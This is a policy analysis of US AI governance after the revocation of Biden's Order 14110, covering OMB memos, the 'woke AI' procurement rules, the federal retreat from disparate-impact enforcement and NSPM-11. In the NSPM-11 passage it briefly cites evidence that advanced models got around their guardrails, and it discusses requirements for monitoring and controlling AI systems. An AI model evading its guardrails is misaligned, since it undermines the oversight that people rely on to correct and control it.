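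Appeals are a weak protection against wrong biometric matches, because agents could detain someone long before anyone reviewed the match. Ensuring that a system is accurate before agencies use it matters more. M-24-18 had advised agencies to get evidence that biometric systems worked reliably across different groups, and to have vendors submit facial-recognition software to NIST for evaluation where practicable. M-25-22 has no such terms, although Vought promised a later "playbook" on biometrics.

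Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI in prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The test, called the WISeR model, is meant to speed up these decisions and covers items that officials consider vulnerable to fraud, waste or inappropriate use. Langevin warns that the software could wrongly flag requests as suspicious, delaying or denying necessary treatment, and that older patients might find the result hard to challenge.

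M-25-21 lists the allocation of care in public insurance among its presumed high-impact uses. Officials could still keep its safeguards from applying to WISeR patients, either by deciding that the software only advises a human reviewer and is not a principal basis for the decision, or by certifying the test as a pilot if they considered it limited enough. Health and Human Services, WISeR's parent department, reported more AI uses than any other agency but classed very few as high-impact, which FedScoop found surprising for a department responsible for public health.

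### The condition on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14319, which requires the large language models that agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

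Vought's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (11 December 2025), told agencies how to carry out the order. Agencies had to include the principles in new contracts from that date, and by 11 March 2026 they had to give staff a way to report AI answers that violated them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

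Vendors must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback. An agency that wants more can ask about training, content filters, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and tests for political bias, such as giving the model matched questions about opposing political positions. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include a state law like Colorado's. The memo does not forbid such changes.

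These demands are fairly mild, given the order's combative title. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* presents them mainly as disclosure duties for contractors. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable". Existing contracts matter because agencies adopted chatbots quickly. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot.

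The neutrality principle applies to how developers build a model and does not limit what agencies use it for. The 2025 inventory includes two tools at the Administration for Children and Families that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with Trump's orders against diversity programmes.

Some of the information could help civil-rights advocates, since a summary of a model's known risks may show that the model works badly for some groups. But the memo applies automatically only to language models. The fraud-scoring software in the benefits example would probably be a simpler statistical system, and no OMB memorandum now specifically requires its vendor to report how often the software wrongly flags people in different demographic groups.

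## Anti-discrimination guidance and enforcement

Private employers, landlords and lenders are not bound by OMB's memoranda, but they must follow the civil-rights statutes, which federal agencies explain and enforce. After January 2025 those agencies took down much of their advice on AI, partly because of Trump's AI orders. In April 2025 Trump signed a separate order on discrimination law, and because of it the agencies began to abandon disparate impact, the doctrine behind much of that advice.

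### The guidance that agencies withdrew

The EEOC enforces federal law against job discrimination. On 27 January 2025, four days after Trump signed Order 14179, the agency removed from its website a document on how that law applies to employers who use AI in hiring, firing and promotion. *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025), an alert to employers from the law firm K&L Gates, treats the removal as a result of Trump's order, although the document predated Biden's AI order.

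The Labor Department was more hesitant. It posted notices that two of its 2024 publications might be out of date, and some old links to them stopped working. Its guide for federal contractors, which section 7 had called for, was still online at the end of January but later disappeared.

| Document | Published | Relation to Order 14110 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC guidance on criminal records in hiring | April 2012 | Predates it | Rescinded 28 October 2026 |
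| EEOC document on AI and job discrimination | May 2023 | Predates it | Removed 27 January 2025 |
| Labor guide to AI for federal contractors | April 2024 | Required by section 7 | Online at the end of January 2025; later removed |
| AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework, from a partnership on accessible technology | September 2024 | Published after it | Marked as possibly outdated, January 2025 |
| Labor best practices on AI for employers | October 2024 | Published after it | Marked as possibly outdated, January 2025 |

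Even the loss of the contractors' guide is hard to attribute to the revocation alone. On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Order 14110, Trump also revoked the 1965 executive order that imposed some of the duties the guide explained. The Labor Department rescinded the regulations under the 1965 order in August 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Even if Order 14110 had survived, part of the guide would have described duties that contractors no longer had.

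The EEOC's 2012 guidance on criminal records bears on automated hiring because software makes it easy to reject everyone with a record. It had advised employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved, and to let rejected applicants explain themselves. Employers can still face private lawsuits over their criminal-record policies, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

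The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) revoked guidance it considered inconsistent with the text of the Fair Housing Act and decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. Landlords seldom buy screening software in order to discriminate, so this priority undercut HUD's 2024 advice on tenant screening, whether or not HUD revoked it.

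Lenders had relied more on examinations than on published guidance. In an examination, regulators inspect a bank's records and can question its lending models without suing. By January 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and two bank regulators had removed disparate impact from their documents and examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026). Outsiders rarely see what examiners ask for, so the change to examinations may have affected banks' behaviour more than the removal of a web page did.

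### How a disparate-impact claim works

Suppose an employer uses software to score applications and interviews everyone above a set score. The tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's pass rate by the men's gives:

0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method has an adverse impact. To meet that benchmark here, the tool would have had to pass at least 48 women.

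The ratio can mislead when few people are screened. If the tool passed six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if men and women were equally likely to pass. With 100 of each, it would appear less than 1% of the time. Courts therefore also look for statistical significance. Popular hiring software screens so many people that even modest gaps can be statistically significant, but showing this requires access to the data.

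A disparate-impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has three stages if it reaches trial. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, ruling against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers without predicting job performance. Congress wrote the burdens of proof into the statute in 1991.

The applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. A single tool with a fixed passing score is easier to isolate than the judgement of 50 managers. If the tool combines hundreds of factors that nobody can separate, the statute allows her to challenge the whole process.

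The employer must then show that the tool is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It could do this by comparing the scores of people it hired with their later performance, or by showing that the tool tests tasks they do on the job. A vendor's claim that its model is generally accurate would be weak evidence about the specific job.

If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. For example, the tool might mark down gaps in employment, which women have more often because of childcare. If a version without that factor passes 52 men and 48 women, a ratio of 0.92, and predicts performance just as well, an employer that insisted on the original would lose.

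Software suits this last stage particularly well because a developer can build many versions of a model and compare them on the same applications. Nobody can test in the same way how a manager would have decided without a particular prejudice.

### Order 14281

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". He made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. He argued mainly that the doctrine "all but requires" companies to consider race and balance their numbers by race to avoid ruinous lawsuits.

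Fear of disparate-impact liability can lead employers to discriminate. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. An employer that added points to every woman's score to reach the four-fifths ratio would also be discriminating. But disparate-impact law allows unequal results if the employer can justify them. In the hiring example, the employer could do so by showing that the scores predict performance and that no equally good alternative exists.

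The order's practical effect has depended on who else can enforce each law.

| Area | Law | Federal action by early December 2026 | Can a private person sue over unintended effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: race, sex, religion, national origin | Title VII | EEOC stopped pursuing claims based on effects alone | Yes |
| Jobs: age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Outside the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion | Yes |
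| Housing, including home loans | Fair Housing Act | HUD proposed deleting its rule | Yes |
| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB ended the doctrine in its rule | In dispute |
| Programmes with federal money | Title VI | Several departments deleted the doctrine from their rules | No |

### Programmes with federal money

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal funds. It covers state benefit agencies, police forces, universities and hospitals, many of which now use software to make or guide decisions. For almost 60 years the Justice Department's regulations had also barred them from using methods with a discriminatory "effect". The Department of Justice (2025) deleted those provisions in a rule that took effect on 10 December 2025, the day it was published.

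*Fourteen States Remind Employers* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Departments of Agriculture, the Interior, Transportation and Labor did the same. The Education Department followed in July 2026. In *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (2026), Catherine Lhamon, who led the department's civil-rights enforcement under Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the government was "closing its eyes to some forms of discrimination" for the first time since 1964. Kimberly Richey, who now holds the post, said schools could address classroom problems without fearing that officials would "weaponize" the law.

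The consequences are clearest for public benefits. If a state runs a food-assistance programme with federal money, and its fraud software wrongly flags three times as many honest claimants from one ethnic group as from another, OMB's rules for federal agencies do not apply. Under the old Title VI regulations, those claimants could have complained to the Agriculture Department, which could have investigated the software's effects. They could not have sued over those effects, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals may not enforce the disparate-impact regulations in court. Once the department gave up its power to investigate such effects, the claimants had no other way to challenge the disparity under federal law unless they could prove intentional discrimination.

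The Justice Department had a comparatively strong legal argument. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, and the Supreme Court observed in *Sandoval* that regulations reaching beyond intentional discrimination were in "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions. Officials also wrote that they would have made the change without Order 14281, which suggests it would probably have happened even if Biden's AI order had stayed in force.

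### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other characteristics. Regulators had applied an "effects test" under the Act since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation. The CFPB removed the test in a final rule on 22 April 2026, adopting its proposal even though most of the about 64,500 comments opposed it (Husch Blackwell, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July.

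For lenders that use machine learning, the most important new wording concerns proxies, neutral facts that stand in for a protected characteristic. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the bureau's commentary, under which proxies count only if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. A model can learn that certain shops or postcodes correlate with missed payments, and if those also correlate with race, it may reject more Black applicants without anyone intending it.

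Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director and the head of OMB, announced the rule and called it part of the "eradication" of discriminatory race-based policies. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that, in practice, regulators would now need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. A lender would have no such emails if its model learned to use the proxy without anyone directing it to.

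The rule leaves two protections in place. The Fair Housing Act still covers home loans, so the greatest change is for credit cards, car loans and small-business lending. The rule's main changes also don't concern lenders' separate duty to give rejected borrowers specific reasons, though borrowers cannot learn from those reasons whether the model rejects people like them more often.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued on 27 May 2026 with another nonprofit, Rise Economy, and two companies. One of the companies, SolasAI, sells software that helps lenders find and reduce bias in their models. Its involvement suggests that the old rule supported a market for such software, though SolasAI has a financial interest in lenders continuing to buy it.

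The plaintiffs say the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics covers effects, as similar language did in *Griggs*. The bureau replies that the Act lacks the effects-based wording found in some other statutes, and that earlier regulators relied on the Act's legislative history instead. Both readings are plausible, and the judge will have to choose between them herself because the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations in 2024.

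She will not do so soon. The plaintiffs never asked for an order suspending the rule, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026), and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Lenders can follow the new rule in the meantime. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed a second challenge in Boston's federal district court on 29 October.

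### Housing

HUD has revised its approach with almost every change of administration. In 2013 it adopted a three-stage test much like Title VII's. In 2020, under Trump, it made claims harder to bring, and in 2023, under Biden, it largely restored the 2013 version, according to National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026). On 14 January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete the rule and leave the question to the courts. It appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

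Deleting the rule would matter less than the repeal of the Title VI regulations, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. A tenant could still sue over screening software, though she would have to meet the Court's strict requirement to prove that the policy caused the disparity. She would lose a stable federal test and HUD's willingness to investigate.

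Lisa Rice, president of the National Fair Housing Alliance, called HUD's proposal another attempt to weaken civil-rights law. The alliance also thinks it would leave housing providers less certain about their duties, according to Davis Vanguard's *Proposed HUD Rule Would Weaken Fair Housing Discrimination Protections* (2026). But the American Bankers Association says the rule HUD wants to remove confused courts and put sound lending practices at risk.

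### The June 2026 opinion on hiring

Title VII was the hardest law for the administration to narrow, because Congress had written disparate impact into it. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, whether the commission's long-standing approach was constitutional. On 9 June the office answered that the approach was unconstitutional.

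The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It does not call for an end to all disparate-impact claims. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act in much the same way. It then reinterprets each stage of a Title VII disparate-impact claim.

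An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Common methods such as aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related from the start. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than an outside cause, produced the disparity. They would also need evidence of an alternative that works equally well, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness were "reasonably debatable", the employer would win.

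The applicant in the hiring example would probably lose under this reading. The employer might not need to compare scores with job performance. It could argue that women pass less often because of childcare, not the software. If retraining the model cost $20,000 or made its predictions slightly less accurate, that might be enough to rule out retraining as an alternative.

The weakest part of the opinion is its presumption that hiring practices are job-related. In 1991, Congress put the burden of demonstrating this on employers, two years after the Supreme Court had eased it. The presumption leaves employers with much less to demonstrate. The office's complaint about paperwork is fairer. It counted between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each of the Uniform Guidelines' methods of justifying a test, which is a lot for a small firm.

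The opinion also creates a problem for developers who want to reduce bias. Under Title VII, employers are expected to adopt an equally effective alternative if it has less disparate impact. Yet the office's lawyers wrote that even race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, and they cited a case that applied similar logic to sex. If a developer stops using employment gaps to screen applicants because they exclude too many women, the Justice Department could condemn a change that Title VII encourages. Some developers may decide it is safer not to test for bias.

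The opinion doesn't bind courts. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, and concludes that workers and states can still bring claims. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warns that withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would remove the "safe harbor" for employers who had validated their tests, while leaving them liable under the statute.

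On 16 October, the commission sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. It planned to finish in November but had not published the rule by early December.

### Enforcement before and after 2025

Federal agencies had brought few cases over AI, even under leaders who wanted to bring them. In the EEOC's best-known settlement, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The age rule was deliberate, so the commission could challenge it without relying on disparate impact. The Justice Department had settled with Meta in 2022 over how the company's systems chose who saw housing advertisements.

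A former EEOC administrative judge told HR Dive (2026) that most of the discrimination cases the commission pursued involved disparate impact. If so, few of them concerned algorithms. The administration therefore ended a line of enforcement that agencies had only started to develop. The loss is hard to measure by counting abandoned AI cases, because there would always have been few of them.

The EEOC gave its staff until 30 September 2025 to close most charges that alleged only disparate impact and to send the people who had filed them letters allowing them to sue on their own, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. It also began withdrawing from its own lawsuits and cut funding for state agencies' work on similar claims. That October, one claimant sued the commission in *Cross v. EEOC*, arguing that the law requires it to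 investigate such charges.

The commission did much of this without the quorum it needs to vote on major policy, which it lacked from January 2025 until Brittany Panuccio joined on 27 October. Three of its five seats are now filled, and the two Republicans can outvote Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat, as they did on criminal records. In June 2026 the commission adopted an enforcement plan that put intentional discrimination first. Kotagal objected that AI tools used in employment decisions can contain "inherent biases".

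In housing, private nonprofit groups handle most complaints, and they have lost capacity too. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says the administration repeatedly tried to cut their federal funding, forcing some to close temporarily and most to reduce services. These groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 the year before. The alliance argues that the drop does not mean there was less discrimination, which is reasonable when there are fewer people to take complaints. The figures are also incomplete, because HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their data with the alliance for the first time since the reports began in 1996. More than 55% of the complaints concerned disability, but the totals do not show how many involved software.

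### Who can still sue

The most closely watched AI hiring case is a private lawsuit that does not depend on any federal agency. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says employers that used Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed against Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, a month after Trump signed Order 14281, she let his age claims proceed as a collective action open to other rejected applicants aged 40 or over.

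The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age out of its opinion because age classifications face less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. Mobley's age claims are therefore less vulnerable to the opinion's reasoning than his race claims would be. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting his argument that Workday could be liable, a kind of help that private plaintiffs have since lost.

In 2024 SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle claims that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers in Massachusetts. The Justice Department and HUD had supported the applicants' reading of the law in court.

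These cases are expensive. An EEOC investigation costs a worker nothing, and the commission can demand an employer's records before anyone sues. A private plaintiff needs lawyers willing to pay for statisticians. Her complaint must also usually describe the disparity well enough to survive a motion to dismiss before she can see the data that would prove it. Large groups of applicants can attract such lawyers, but a person rejected by a small local employer probably cannot.

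States can fill part of the gap. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, declared in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact claims remained lawful and enforceable. The guidance created no new rights, but New York has changed its own law to support such claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from discriminating through AI. Workers elsewhere may have to rely on federal courts.

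National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that a large disparity an employer cannot explain may be evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC says it now prioritises, as well as of disparate impact. Companies therefore have a reason to keep testing their software, though the article comes from lawyers, whose profession sells advice on such tests.

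The EEOC also plans to propose ending the Uniform Guidelines' requirement to keep data on how selection procedures affect applicants by race, sex and ethnicity, which could make the tests harder to do. Employers would still have to keep general hiring records, and some states would still require demographic data. But if an employer in another state stopped recording how many women applied, nobody could calculate the 0.67 ratio that the hiring claim starts from.

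## Whether one combined order made either agenda easier to remove

Biden could have signed three orders instead of one. The argument for a single order is that a broad package attracts broad support, and that present and future harms are the same problem because both come from companies releasing systems without making sure they are safe. The argument against it is that civil-rights and frontier-safety advocates each acquired the other's opponents. Critics of diversity policy disliked the equity language and critics of regulation disliked the reporting duty, so both had a reason to want the whole order revoked.

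### What the drafters said

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the drafting. In *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile published three days after the signing, he refused to choose between the harms AI was already causing and those it might cause later. "My job is to lose sleep over both," he said, and he thought Biden believed "both sides of the argument are right". The White House worried about home-made bioweapons, but Reed was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

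Civil-rights advocate Alexandra Reeve Givens, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the same reporter in late summer 2023 that she and her allies were trying to keep the White House focused on algorithmic bias while generative AI was changing the conversation. She was "thrilled" with the final order. Her account suggests that without a combined order, the White House would probably have issued one that said less about discrimination, rather than a separate order on civil rights.

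These accounts show that Reed saw the two kinds of harm as connected, but not that he combined them to win support or to make the order harder to repeal. Reporters drew that conclusion themselves. Politico's *Biden's executive order papers over growing divisions on AI* (2023) took the order's scale as a sign that the White House wanted to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions". CEPA, a think tank, reported the view of some critics that an order meant to satisfy everyone might satisfy nobody.

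Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, came closer to discussing durability in a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said the administration had been building a foundation for the next team, "whether it was us or someone else". But his example was the AI Safety Institute, and he did not say that the single order had protected anything.

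Politico reported that the order quickly won support from both the technology industry and its critics. That support was of little use in January 2025, because praising an order is much easier than defending it against a new president. Some AI companies later asked Trump to keep the AI Safety Institute, according to WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025), but they were defending an office they found useful, not the whole order.

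### Whether one agenda exposed the other

The best-documented case of one agenda harming the other is a letter that Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent to the research organisation RAND on 13 September 2024. Cruz attacked section 4, which contained the reporting duty, rather than the guidance on hiring or housing. He said companies would have to show how well their models met "woke AI 'safety' standards" written by NIST. He compared this with what he called the administration's censorship of social media, since officials had justified both by citing vague "harms".

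Cruz also quoted the speech on the range of AI risks that Vice President Harris had used to bring the civil-rights and frontier-safety agendas together. He argued from it that safety was a cover for controlling speech. The order's broad definition of red-teaming gave his argument weak support.

But Cruz exploited the two agendas' shared vocabulary more than their inclusion in one order. Harris could have given the same speech about three separate orders, and Cruz could have called a stand-alone reporting duty "woke" too. His other complaints had nothing to do with equity, and frontier-safety advocates would have faced them whatever else Biden signed. He said the order protected established AI companies, and he objected to RAND's part in drafting section 4. RAND had described its role as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that it had supplied substantial drafts.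 Cruz also objected to RAND's ties to Anthropic and to Open Philanthropy, which had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risks.

There is less evidence that the reporting duty harmed the civil-rights provisions. The 2024 Republican platform put both complaints in one sentence, but some of the duty's leading opponents distinguished it from the rest of the order. Neil Chilson, for example, accepted that Biden could set rules for the government's own AI.

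Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House from April to August 2025, told Thompson (2026), in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*, that people sometimes exaggerate how much Biden's officials regulated, but that those officials were putting up "scaffolding" for a significant regulatory regime later. Buchanan's "foundation" describes much the same thing more favorably. If Trump's advisers shared Ball's view in January, the order's breadth may also have hurt it by making even its modest provisions look like the start of something larger. However, Ball arrived three months after the revocation, so he did not see firsthand why Trump's staff put the order on the list.

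### Measures outside the package

Biden and Trump both dealt with some of the same subjects in other documents, which allows a rough test of whether packaging mattered.

| Measure | Signed | Contents | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13960 on government AI | Trump, 3 December 2020 | Wider use of AI, with principles that include civil rights | Kept by Biden and Trump |
| Orders 13985 and 14091 on racial equity | Biden, 20 January 2021 and 16 February 2023 | Equity across federal programmes | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
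| Order 14110 on AI | Biden, 30 October 2023 | The combined package | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) | Biden, 24 October 2024 | Military and intelligence AI, including model testing and protection of rights | Replaced 5 June 2026 |
| Order 14141 on data centres | Biden, 14 January 2025 | Federal land for AI infrastructure, with clean-energy conditions | Revoked 23 July 2025 |

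Trump would probably have revoked the civil-rights provisions in Section 7 on the same day even if Biden had issued them as a separate order. The clearest evidence is that he revoked both racial-equity orders that day along with Order 14110, although neither regulated frontier developers. The 2021 racial-equity order was first on his list of revocations.

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he left in place Biden's Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three federal sites each that companies could lease for data centres and new clean-energy plants. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted two days after the revocation that both this order and a recent Biden cybersecurity order with a section on AI were still intact. WilmerHale found the data-centre order's survival unsurprising, since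 Trump wanted more data centres and the energy to run them.

The order stayed in force, but officials were not carrying it out as Biden intended. Neither department had publicly listed its sites by 2 April, though the deadline was 28 February. Joshua Geltzer, a former Biden White House lawyer, explained in Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* (2025) that the Energy Department then asked companies about 16 possible sites and dropped the emphasis on clean energy. In July, Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, reproduced by Counsel Stack, which keeps the offer of federal land for data centres but includes gas turbines and coal power equipment in the equipment it covers.

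His 2020 order shows that a reference to civil rights was not enough to get a measure revoked. Givens told MeriTalk that agencies' work under Biden's order had been "largely in line with the priorities President Trump laid out" in his first term. If she was right, it mattered a good deal which president had issued an order, because Trump kept his own and revoked Biden's. But the orders also differed in substance, since the 2020 order did not require private developers to report anything and section 7 of Biden's order covered discrimination in much more detail.

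### The national security memoranda

NSM-25 is the most useful comparison because it was also a package. Order 14110 had called for the nearly 40-page memorandum, which was the most comprehensive American policy on AI and national security up to then, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. It directed agencies to adopt advanced AI quickly and made the AI Safety Institute the industry's main point of contact in government. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses and set minimum practices for them.

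Shortly before Trump took office, Shaw's *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025) pointed out that he could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Instead, it went into the review of Biden's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* suggested that he might cut its regulatory or reporting requirements but keep most of it, because Biden had designed it to promote American leadership. The memorandum stayed in force for more than 16 months of Trump's term.

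Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), accused NSM-25 of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The first charge resembles the case against Order 14110, but it does not explain the timing, since Trump had left NSM-25 in place for over a year.

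The second charge explains it better. In early 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that the ban on such "kill switches" cannot be separated from the Anthropic dispute. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also cites evidence that advanced models had got around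 their guardrails.

Trump's officials kept much of what frontier-safety advocates would consider part of their agenda. NSPM-11 requires national security systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, tells agencies to prioritise research on it, and calls for standard testing methods within 120 days. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" between the two memoranda.

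Civil-rights advocates lost more. Trump also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", and EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that he had put no comparable framework in its place. NSPM-11 requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties and the Constitution, but EPIC pointed out that it gives agencies little guidance on how to comply. Some of its privacy language also refers only to "American citizens", although constitutional protections apply to noncitizens in the United States too.

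Horowitz and EPIC can both be right, because Horowitz assessed the policy as a whole and EPIC assessed its protection of individuals. EPIC's objection may also become less serious. The memorandum required officials to write a governance policy for national security systems by 3 September 2026 and to make it as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, OMB's civilian guidance. A policy that followed M-25-21 closely would include impact assessments and human oversight, though not the old framework's list of prohibited uses.

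Trump kept NSM-25's emphasis on testing and control but dropped its detailed protections for individuals. If combining the two agendas in one document led to the removal of both, one would expect him to have discarded the whole memorandum.

### Subject, authorship and packaging

Which president issued a measure in the table best predicts whether it survived. Every Biden document is gone, while Trump's 2020 order remains. Subject matter better predicts how quickly a measure was removed and whether Trump replaced it with something similar. He removed the equity orders at once, but kept the data-centre order and NSM-25 for a time and then reissued much of their substance.

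Combining the two agendas in one order explains less about their removal. The standalone racial-equity orders were revoked on the first day, so a measure did not have to be part of a broad AI package to be an early target. NSM-25 covered several agendas and lasted more than a year, so combining agendas did not guarantee quick removal.

Biden issued no separate order on developer reporting, which would have been the most useful comparison for frontier safety. The closest available evidence is what the Commerce Department did after the revocation. It could still have surveyed companies again under the Defense Production Act or finished its proposed rule, but there is no public sign that it did either. In April 2025, WilmerHale saw no indication that officials intended to finish the rule. If officials had wanted the reporting requirement and lost it only because it was in the same order as section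 7's civil-rights provisions, they had ways to restore it.

Combining the provisions could still have made the reporting duty easier to remove, because restoring it would have required an official to argue for it inside an administration hostile to regulation. A narrow order might also have attracted less attention. In July 2024, before NSM-25 or the data-centre order existed, Republicans promised to repeal Order 14110, and a landmark order makes a better campaign target than a technical one about surveys. But the reporting duty was not obscure, and critics had already attacked its legal basis. If Biden had signed three orders instead of one, Trump could have revoked them all by adding two lines to his list of 78.

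This comparison is very small, and the measures differ in several ways. Trump sent Biden's national security memoranda to a separate review, so NSM-25 may have been left off the January list because of its legal form rather than its contents. Biden signed the data-centre order only six days before the list was issued, and Trump's staff may have prepared most of the list by then. How far the work had got also mattered. In its explainer *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, Americans for Responsible Innovation expected finished projects to outlast the order more easily than guidelines, programmes or regulations. These cases count against the claim that combining the agendas in one order decided the outcome, but they cannot rule out a smaller effect.

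### What Congress had already required

The government-use strand had an advantage over the other two because a 2020 law required OMB to guide agencies on AI, whatever happened to Biden's order. In Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025), Nik Marda, a former official in Biden's White House science office, feared that Trump was trying to "strip all the civil rights protections" from the government's use of AI. He pointed out that both the 2020 law and Trump's 2020 order named civil rights as an objective.

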